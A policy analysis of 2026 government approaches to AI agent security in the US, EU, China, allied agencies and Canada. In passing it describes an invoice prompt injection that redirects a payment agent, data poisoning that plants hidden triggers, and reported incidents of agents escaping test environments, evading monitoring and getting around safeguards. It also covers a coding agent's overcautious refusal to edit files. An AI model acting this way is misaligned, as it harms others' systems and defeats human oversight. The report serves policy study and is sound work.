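*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026, has two sentences on agentic AI, one more than Canada's national AI strategy of that June. The administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt attackers on a larger scale, and to use diplomacy to ensure that AI, including agents, advances innovation and global stability.

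The strategy contains nothing on agents' identity, permissions, human approval or logging. It mentions liability once, as a matter to "address" while simplifying cyber regulation in general. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* states that neither the strategy nor the accompanying executive order creates new regulatory obligations for universities and colleges. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, criticised the strategy for containing nothing specific on agents. The White House left the detail to later documents, as is common with strategies, but gave no date for any document on agents.

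The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been more specific in January 2026, when it published a request for comment on agent security. The centre asked about new threats, gaps in existing methods, and ways to limit and monitor an agent's access. Crovitz and colleagues quote it as acknowledging that worries about security "hinder adoption today". A request for comment collects evidence for later standards and imposes no duties.

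FDD replied on 9 March with a list of NIST standards that would need changing. One, for systems engineering, is written for software that does only what its programmers specified. A guide to secure AI development covers models but not the deployment of agents. NIST's catalogue of security controls relies on logs to attribute each action to a particular actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents. In early 2026, NIST was still preparing additions to the catalogue to cover agents, which federal agencies were already deploying.

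FDD's main proposal is to use the government's purchasing power. Agencies would buy only agents that met the updated standards, and would give each one only the autonomy its task requires, a principle called least agency. They would test agents before authorising them and again after major updates. Government suppliers would then have to meet the standards without Congress passing a new AI law, but companies that sell only to private customers would not have to.

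FDD also argues that most agent failures happen because somebody gave the agent authority it should never have had. Engineers should therefore start from the worst possible outcome and make it impossible. The furniture maker could let its agent pay only bank accounts on an approved list that the agent cannot edit. Then, even if an instruction hidden in an invoice fooled the model, the agent could not send money to a criminal's new account. FDD concedes that this method works best for dangers that people can define in advance, and that monitoring and human oversight must deal with the rest.

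### What the allied cyber agencies advise

The strictest advice came from the agencies that defend networks. Six of them jointly wrote the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), two from the United States (CISA and the National Security Agency) and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Organisations that do use agents should maintain visibility of them. The agencies treat unclear accountability as a separate risk, alongside excessive privileges, poor configuration, unexpected behaviour, and weaknesses in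 a system's structure. Their guidance does not change who is legally liable under each country's law.

Under this advice, the furniture maker should not let an agent pay bills, because payments are neither low-risk nor easy to reverse. IMDA's general framework would allow it with suitable limits and human approval. The more cautious advice is easier to follow correctly, but it rules out much of what companies are buying agents to do.

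The guidance is also in tension with the American strategy. An agent needs extensive access to a network to defend it, and few tasks are more sensitive. The White House promised in March to adopt such agents rapidly, but two US security agencies have endorsed the guidance, which urges more caution. Officials could reconcile the strategy with the guidance by giving defensive agents narrow permissions. The strategy says only that agents should increase the scale of network defence "securely", and does not define the word.

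### China's planned standard

Chinese officials have gone furthest towards binding rules specifically for agents. The internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that sorts agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and may require registration, testing and recalls. Bisconti and colleagues explain that in lower-risk fields the policy relies mostly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The officials count office work among these fields, although the researchers' own office simulation produced unsafe changes in more than four out of ten cases.

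China's standards body has also announced a mandatory national standard on agent security. It is expected to cover identity checks, permissions, tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, logging and emergency shutdown. The list resembles Singapore's, but suppliers would have to comply with China's. The standard was still in development in May 2026, and its value will depend on details such as which operations count as high-risk.

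| Text | Who should act? | Agents' permissions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Minimum tools and data; no more authority than the user has | Voluntary |
| US cyber strategy | Federal government | Not covered | No new duties for companies |
| US centre's request for comment | Anyone who wishes to reply | Asks how to limit and monitor access | None |
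| Allied guidance | Governments, infrastructure operators and industry | No broad or unrestricted access; low-risk tasks only | Voluntary |
| China's planned standard | Suppliers of agent applications | Rules on permissions and tools | Binding once final |

### Would security standards speed adoption?

Crovitz and colleagues work at the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda. They take the action plan's argument that a lack of clear standards slows adoption and apply it to agents. Autonomy and access to tools make agents useful but also hard to control, so cautious organisations wait to adopt them.

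Crovitz and colleagues propose security standards for the companies that develop frontier models, clear guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and public money for research on reliability. They want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that AI companies may share threat information without breaking antitrust law. They also worry about data poisoning. Researchers showed in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and every agent built on that model could inherit it.

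Their best evidence concerns federal agencies, where the US centre itself reported that security worries were holding back adoption. The case is weaker for private companies. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, even though there was no settled standard. But experiments take little commitment, and some of those companies may be waiting for better security before they trust an agent with real work.

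Like the action plan's case for voluntary standards, the argument is also weak on harm to people other than the buyer. Six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. This helps the user, but the website's owner cannot tell the agent from a human customer. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching something for its user works just like a human assistant. A standard that required agents to identify themselves might be good for the internet, but it would not make Comet more attractive to buyers.

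### Escaped agents and the case for ordinary controls

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that several experienced security professionals disagreed with people who took this as a sign that such agents would soon be impossible to control.

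Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour. These controls make agents somewhat slower and less capable, which Hartman called a familiar trade-off in cybersecurity. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work, persist or escape the police.

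Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, responded to the fear that a model could copy itself to thousands of ordinary computers by saying that the most capable models need extremely expensive machines, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a good answer to that fear, but an agent can still do serious damage without copying itself, because it can break into other systems while the model keeps running where it is.

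*Boiling the Frog* gives the sceptics some support. The unsafe changes in the test were simple file edits, and Bisconti and colleagues expect that filtering what an agent may write and requiring human approval for important files would prevent many of them. But the agent software they tested did not reliably enforce such limits by default. Reducing unsafe changes can also make an agent much less useful. When they ran GPT-5.3 Codex through OpenAI's Codex software, the rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, mainly because the agent rarely changed files at all, even for harmless requests.

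Known controls may therefore be enough for many agents, if someone installs them and accepts slower or less capable products. This does not justify leaving the controls voluntary. The professionals Johnson interviewed also criticised the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review, and former officials among them blamed both regulators and companies for not using existing methods.

### The European Union's questions

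The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and has no separate rules for agents. It regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capability. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

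The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission an early chance to use its powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both as soon as that month.

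Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. The exemption makes sense because developers need to test dangerous behaviour in a laboratory to learn how to prevent it, and requiring approval for each experiment could delay this work.

However, the Act does not extend this exemption to testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's network is in the real world, but its developer had meant to keep it in a closed environment and may say that no real-world test took place. The Commission would then have to show either that "real-world testing" includes accidents or that some other duty applied, for example because the company already sold the model. If it fails, European officials will have few powers over the tests from which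 these agents escaped, although they will have powers over the models that people buy.

The Act also sets rules for high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications. If an employee asks a general-purpose agent to do this, Bisconti and colleagues argue, the company that supplied the agent would normally carry the provider's duties, unless it had consistently excluded such uses in its terms and marketing. They rely partly on non-binding draft guidance from the Commission, which treats several linked AI systems as a single high-risk system. In the spring of 2026, EU lawmakers were expected to postpone the duties for such uses until December 2027.

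Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe in July 2026, see a wider gap. Cybersecurity rules are written for human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in steps. Agents can search for weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and attack in rapid, continuous cycles. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that the EU monitor such activity in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models.

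They illustrate this dependence with a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. European defenders who relied on those models would have suddenly lost them. Of the three recommendations, monitoring most directly addresses the speed of agents. But it would require access to records that American companies often hold, so the EU might need legal powers over those companies before it could monitor much.

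### Does stricter regulation go with safer agents?

Bisconti and colleagues compared their nine models by the location of the developer's headquarters and found no clear match between a region's regulatory preparedness and the safety of its agents. If the strictness of regulation determined how safely agents behave, European models should do well.

| Developer's headquarters | Models tested | Lowest rate of unsafe changes | Highest rate of unsafe changes |
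|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 20.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 92.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
| China | 5 | 20.6% (GLM 5.1) | 87.2% (Seed 2.0 Lite) |
| European Union | 1 | 50.6% (Devstral 2512) | 50.6% (Devstral 2512) |

The only European model, from the French company Mistral, did worse than six of the other eight. The differences among American models and among Chinese models are much larger than the difference between the best model from each country. These results fit Bisconti and colleagues' inference that a developer's training decisions matter more than its location.

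The comparison includes only one EU model, too few to support much of a conclusion about Europe. The researchers also ran each scenario only once per model, although agents can behave differently from one run to the next. Some of the models tested, such as Haiku and Flash Lite, are small and cheap, and may not be representative of their developers' best models. The agents worked only with files, so the results may not apply to agents that browse the web or handle email.

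Comparing companies by headquarters also does not separate those the AI Act covers from those it does not, because American and Chinese developers that sell their models in the EU must follow the Act too. When the researchers ran their tests, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The results are a reason not to assume that European agents are safer because European law is stricter. Measuring the law's effect would require testing the same developers' agents before and after August 2026.

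## The United States in 2026: from voluntary standards to testing frontier models

The European Commission can question AI developers because the EU already had an AI law when the agents escaped. The United States still had no general AI law in 2026, and some states had begun to write their own. On 20 March the White House (2026) sent Congress the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of proposals for federal legislation that would limit those state laws.

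Trump had commissioned the proposals in Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The July 2025 action plan mostly assigned work to federal agencies. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that the proposals went further by asking Congress to legislate.

### The March proposals to Congress

The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with one light national standard. States could no longer regulate AI development, because the administration argues that it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and their rules for how state offices use AI.

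If a criminal hijacked the furniture maker's payment agent, a state could still prosecute the criminal, but it probably could not require the developer of the underlying model to test for hijacking before release.

Security gets much less space. The White House says Congress should ensure that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and that they plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It also proposes stronger policing of AI impersonation scams. Neither proposal specifies a date or a sum of money. The White House opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules, and prefers to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

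The case for a single standard is reasonable because a developer releases the same model in every state, and fifty different testing rules would cost a lot without making the model proportionately safer. But the March proposals would remove state rules on development without creating a federal duty to test. Cara Labrador of IAPS warned about this in 2025, arguing that Congress should pass federal safeguards if it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

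In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking Senate leaders for a different arrangement, with a federal minimum that states could exceed, government-written safety standards, and mandatory independent audits. The Senate was still working on a bill at the time.

### Mythos Preview and a delayed order

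In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems.

Attackers and defenders can both ask a model like this to search a program for flaws, and both will get the same list. An attacker then needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender such as a bank has to fix all of them, or at least the serious ones, and test that each fix does not break anything else. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds later told the White House that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months.

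If defenders get such a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can start fixing flaws before attackers start looking for them. This was hard to arrange under the 2025 action plan, which asked for tests of frontier models but had no procedure for deciding when a model was dangerous enough to hold back or who should get early access.

The administration's approach changed that spring. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the White House had favoured deregulation but quickly tightened its approach once the cyber risks of AI models became obvious. Officials drafted an executive order, but Trump postponed signing it in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, compared with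 up to 90 in one draft.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through CISA lead the part of the order on frontier models. They must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department acting through NIST. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although the centre had been testing frontier models for the government.

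The departments first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of scored tests, to measure how capable a model is at "advanced cyber" tasks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Both were due within 60 days, by 1 August.

Biden's 2023 order set its threshold in computing power, which a developer can calculate before training begins. An ability threshold is harder to apply because someone has to test the model, but it can catch a small model that is very good at hacking. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American criteria with the EU's public ones. It presumes that agencies will update the tests as models improve, since the new order requires them to develop and "maintain" the process.

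The director of the NSA then determines whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon. Officials may share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order has no procedure for a developer that disagrees with the result.

The same departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

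In the order, the government's 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as 30 days before publication. If a developer wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public release would come some time after 1 October, and the order does not set how long the partners should have the model to themselves. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week.

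The vulnerability clearinghouse had an earlier deadline of 2 July. The Treasury was to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who could choose whether to join. Its first job is to coordinate scanning, so that companies don't all search the same program and send its maintainers duplicate reports. It also checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first, and helps distribute the fixes. This could be very useful because AI can find flaws much faster than a small team of volunteers can repair them.

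CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber tools. Those tools can include covered frontier models, where appropriate. The budget office had to look for existing grant money that could support AI vulnerability detection.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to break into or damage a computer. The order cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. It mentions AI agents only in this passage, as tools that criminals might use to get data unlawfully. Hijacking the furniture maker's agent would probably fall under this priority. The phone call with the finance director's cloned voice might not, because the caller never breaks into a computer, but it would still be a crime.

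Finally, the frontier section includes a limit. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

| Provision | Who acts? | By when? | With what money? | Under what legal force? | How will anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA; NSA director decides | 1 August 2026 | No sum | Directs agencies | No public measure |
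| Early access to models | Developers and the same agencies | Framework due 1 August 2026 | No sum | Voluntary for developers | No measure |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury, with companies | 2 July 2026 | No sum | Voluntary for companies | No measure |
| Defence of civilian networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July 2026 | No sum | Directives bind federal agencies | No measure |
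| Prosecution of AI-enabled intrusion | Attorney general | No date | No sum | Existing criminal law | No measure |

The order is much clearer about offices and deadlines than the 2025 action plan was, but funding is an obvious gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The report also says it is unclear which organisations should build the tests, and with what resources.

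### Orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in June

The agencies were still designing the voluntary framework when the government intervened directly. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued the directive that led Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually, according to 高.

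These events made it unclear what "voluntary" meant. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions, including the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether companies could actually refuse. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what criteria it used to evaluate models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted clear, public rules written with Congress instead of temporary instructions that kept changing.

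Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, tells defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The NSA decides which models are covered and may get early access to them, and it is now also one of the agencies told to use them more. The Congressional Research Service expects the review window to let agencies explore both defensive and offensive uses of a model. That is a legitimate interest for a spy agency, but a developer may wonder whether the NSA will report every flaw the model finds or keep some for its own operations.

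In August the White House also published a technology strategy. *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026) discusses the strategy's consequences for the armed forces and for competition with China. The procedures for testing models still came from the June order.

### What was ready by 1 August

The clearinghouse came first. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in mid-July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities. The group's description closely matches that of the order's clearinghouse, though the White House announced it about two weeks after the deadline.

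On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The tests and the threshold are classified, as the order required. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, but that officials kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day, staff from more than a dozen companies went through the document at the White House. People there were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so it is unclear how final the framework was. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

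The tests themselves should be secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government worries about most. But knowing how to apply for a test, who makes the decision and how long it takes doesn't help a company cheat on it. The White House withheld these details too, so neither Congress nor the public could check whether the framework did what Trump had ordered.

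Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Open models were not yet as capable as the best American closed models, and many of the important open ones come from China, whose developers would have little reason to volunteer them for testing. So the exemption probably ruled out few useful tests in August.

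This could become a serious gap within a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so if a closed model crossed the cyber threshold in August 2026, an open one might do the same between November 2026 and August 2027. Officials would then have their weakest procedure for open models, which nobody can withdraw.

### The September accord

Pressure for stricter rules grew after the summer's hacking incidents. Trump responded by defending a hands-off approach and dismissing warnings of catastrophe. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that administration officials consistently justified fewer rules by pointing to the danger of Chinese dominance in AI.

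On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed an accord with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

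The accord is voluntary. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He also said he would name someone to oversee it.

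External audits would improve on companies declaring their own models safe. Board committees could also help, because directors would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't been told about a problem. However, companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The accord also asks the auditor to check whether a company's controls work, but a company may choose weak controls and follow them perfectly.

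Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including by developing better safety methods. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing when models were becoming more capable of harm. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the risks.

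The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But the same day, Trump promised that the government would not support guardrails or limit the development of AI. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### The task force and the senators' letters

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also has a leading role. Members of the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

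The task force partly addressed a complaint from the summer that no single official was responsible for AI oversight. In August, the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were sharing the work. Companies now had one person to call, Clayton. But Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that Clayton's main job was to run the intelligence agencies and that CISA still had no visible part in the project.

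Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, got around safeguards, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. Some of these incidents may be minor, and we cannot tell from the count how many caused harm, but it suggests that there were more cases than the few in the news.

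The senators wanted NIST to develop standards faster and asked the administration to give the US centre the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they also proposed that the centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories run independent tests, with qualified private testers adding to the government's capacity. Johnson reports that the request included testing for sandbox evasion.

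By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Closer contact could help the White House act quickly on a worrying test result, but it could also put pressure on testers who find a problem in a model the president wants to promote. Outsiders would be more likely to notice such pressure if the centre published its methods and results.

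### Reporting AI-powered attacks

The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the talks covered banking, energy and emergency services, as well as standards for AI developers.

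A bank that reports an attack also admits that someone got past its defences. Its customers may sue and its regulator may open an investigation, so its lawyers will often advise it to say as little as possible. Other banks then don't learn about the method until an attacker uses it on them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this problem by giving companies some legal protection when they share information about threats. It was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

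Renewing the law would be a sensible first step, because companies would otherwise grow more afraid of legal consequences just as the government asked them to report more. Deciding how far the protection should go is harder. If reporting an attack gave a bank complete immunity, a careless bank could escape responsibility by reporting promptly. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using the report itself in court but still let customers sue over the poor security that allowed the attack.

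Victims may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI. Several American banks have said that they can't distinguish a rogue agent from one accessing an account for a customer. In a second letter on 17 November, Cantwell and Rounds raised this concern, warned that the country's defences "are not keeping pace" with AI's ability to find flaws, and asked for a national effort on defensive AI. A reporting scheme limited to attacks known to involve AI would miss many relevant cases. It would be better to collect reports of all serious intrusions and ask victims what signs of automation they noticed.

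The November meeting produced topics for discussion. It did not produce a duty to report, a form to fill in or a date.

### Is a secret cyber test enough?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. This matters because early access lets a bank repair its systems before the public release, and may also let a software company learn to build products with the model before its competitors can. Large companies with offices in Washington are more likely to know whom to ask for access.

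Officials need some discretion, and there may be good reasons to keep the partners' names secret, since thieves would otherwise know where to look for an unreleased model. But the government could still publish the criteria for choosing them. It could, for example, favour organisations that maintain widely used software or run essential services and can show that they would protect the model from theft. Rural hospitals and community banks, which Trump specifically wanted to help, would then know how to qualify.

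A second objection is that the threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The US centre can still examine biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements with developers, but the order's provisions for the NSA's determination, the 30 days of access and the selection of partners apply only to cyber risks.

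The tests may also miss some of the behaviour that alarmed people in 2026. A benchmark of cyber abilities measures what a model can do when asked, but not whether it will break into another company's network without being asked. The agents that escaped were able to hack, but they also did so against their developers' wishes, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in how likely they are to do that. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump, and that shift leaves out questions such as whether a model will act against its developers' wishes.

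Washington also made little progress in 2026 on clear vocabulary and standards that auditors can verify, both of which the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* supports. "Covered frontier model" has a secret definition, "robust internal controls" has no definition in the part of the accord that news reports describe, and "super intelligence" now means any AI. Without a published standard, an external auditor's opinion on a company's controls under the accord will mostly reflect the auditor's own judgement.

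### Who decides when a model gets tested?

Critics also say that the government depends on companies to assess their own models. This is only partly true of Executive Order 14409. The NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, but only if the developer submits it. A company that doesn't think its model is dangerous, or doesn't want to find out, can release it without an NSA assessment. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

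The timing of the government's access is another problem, because it comes shortly before a model goes to trusted partners, and developers use their models internally for some time before that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent such an escape. ARI and its partners asked for examination before both internal and external deployment, which fits the evidence from 2026 better.

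Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress," according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Hogue-Spears sees no obvious basis in existing national security laws for forcing companies to submit their models.

This is a good defence of the order's legal form, but the president may have somewhat more legal power than it suggests. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of very large models to report to the government, although a court might have agreed with the conservatives who thought this abused the law. Still, requiring a report is a smaller step than taking a model for 30 days, and the government would at least learn which models exist. Trump could also have asked Congress in March to require testing, but he asked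 it to limit state laws instead.

### Can a company refuse?

Other people worry that the voluntary review will become compulsory in practice. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight and advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Officials find it easier to expect a review once companies plan around it.

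The order's clause ruling out licensing applies only to what its own section on frontier models authorises. It does not limit the export control laws, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic two weeks later. A developer can decline the review, but it knows that the government may be able to take its model off the market by other means. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that the result is soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk.

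Critics on both sides have a point here. The framework is too weak to make a reluctant developer submit a model that officials haven't noticed. It also gives developers that officials have noticed little protection against arbitrary decisions, because they may not know the threshold and the order gives them no right of appeal.

According to 高, the companies want different things from Congress. Anthropic supports mandatory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard, which it would reach by having several large states pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt. Google prefers voluntary audits checked by an independent body that industry supports and the government supervises. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models,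 which they say improve competition and cyber defence.

Developers have commercial reasons for these positions. A strict testing law costs a large company less, relative to its revenue, than a new competitor, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. But a law could help even a company that dislikes regulation. Congress could give officials firm power to test and block models while making the criteria public, setting a deadline for each decision and letting the developer challenge it in court.

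## Canada's "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 and its critics

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a national strategy called AI for All. His officials wrote it when agent hijacking and voice cloning were already well known, so it is a fair test of how far a new strategy commits a government to addressing these threats.

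The strategy mainly aims to get more Canadians to use AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. It forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a nearly C$200 billion gain in economic output. Its six pillars cover protection, skills, adoption, computing infrastructure, Canadian AI companies and foreign alliances. The strategy contains C$2.3 billion in spending, according to *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026).

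### What Pillar 1 promises

Pillar 1, on protecting Canadians and their democracy, contains ten actions. Four concern law and democracy: a new consumer privacy law, online safety laws, protection of elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference, and a continuing review of the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies use personal information. The other six concern AI systems and the people who use them to carry out attacks.

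The Canadian AI Safety Institute would get C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". If it publishes its methods and results, Canadians will learn more from it than Americans can from the NSA's secret tests. But the strategy does not give the institute a right to see models before release. The institute's founding budget in 2024 was also C$50 million, spread over five years. The government has not said how many years the new money covers, so the yearly budget could double or grow more slowly. Small businesses would get C$700 million in subsidised computing power, fourteen times as much, but this is only a rough guide to the government's priorities because computers cost more than researchers.

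The strategy calls for Canada to work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats, but it does not say what the companies would do. Most of them are foreign, and Canada can only ask for their help. It has more leverage over Canadian AI firms, since it plans a C$500 million fund that could take equity stakes in them and wants the federal government to become a major customer. The government could have required firms that take this money to let the institute test their models, but the strategy does not do so.

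**Transparency** covers watermarking and similar ways to tell people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. The government promises only to "work on" it. Watermarks help when the company that made the content cooperates, but a criminal can use a model that doesn't add them, and an employee who answers a phone call has no label to check.

A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme would help buyers recognise trustworthy products. Certifying a payment agent as a product would not be enough, because the customer sets its permissions. A useful certificate would state which tools and permissions the testers used and lapse after a major update.

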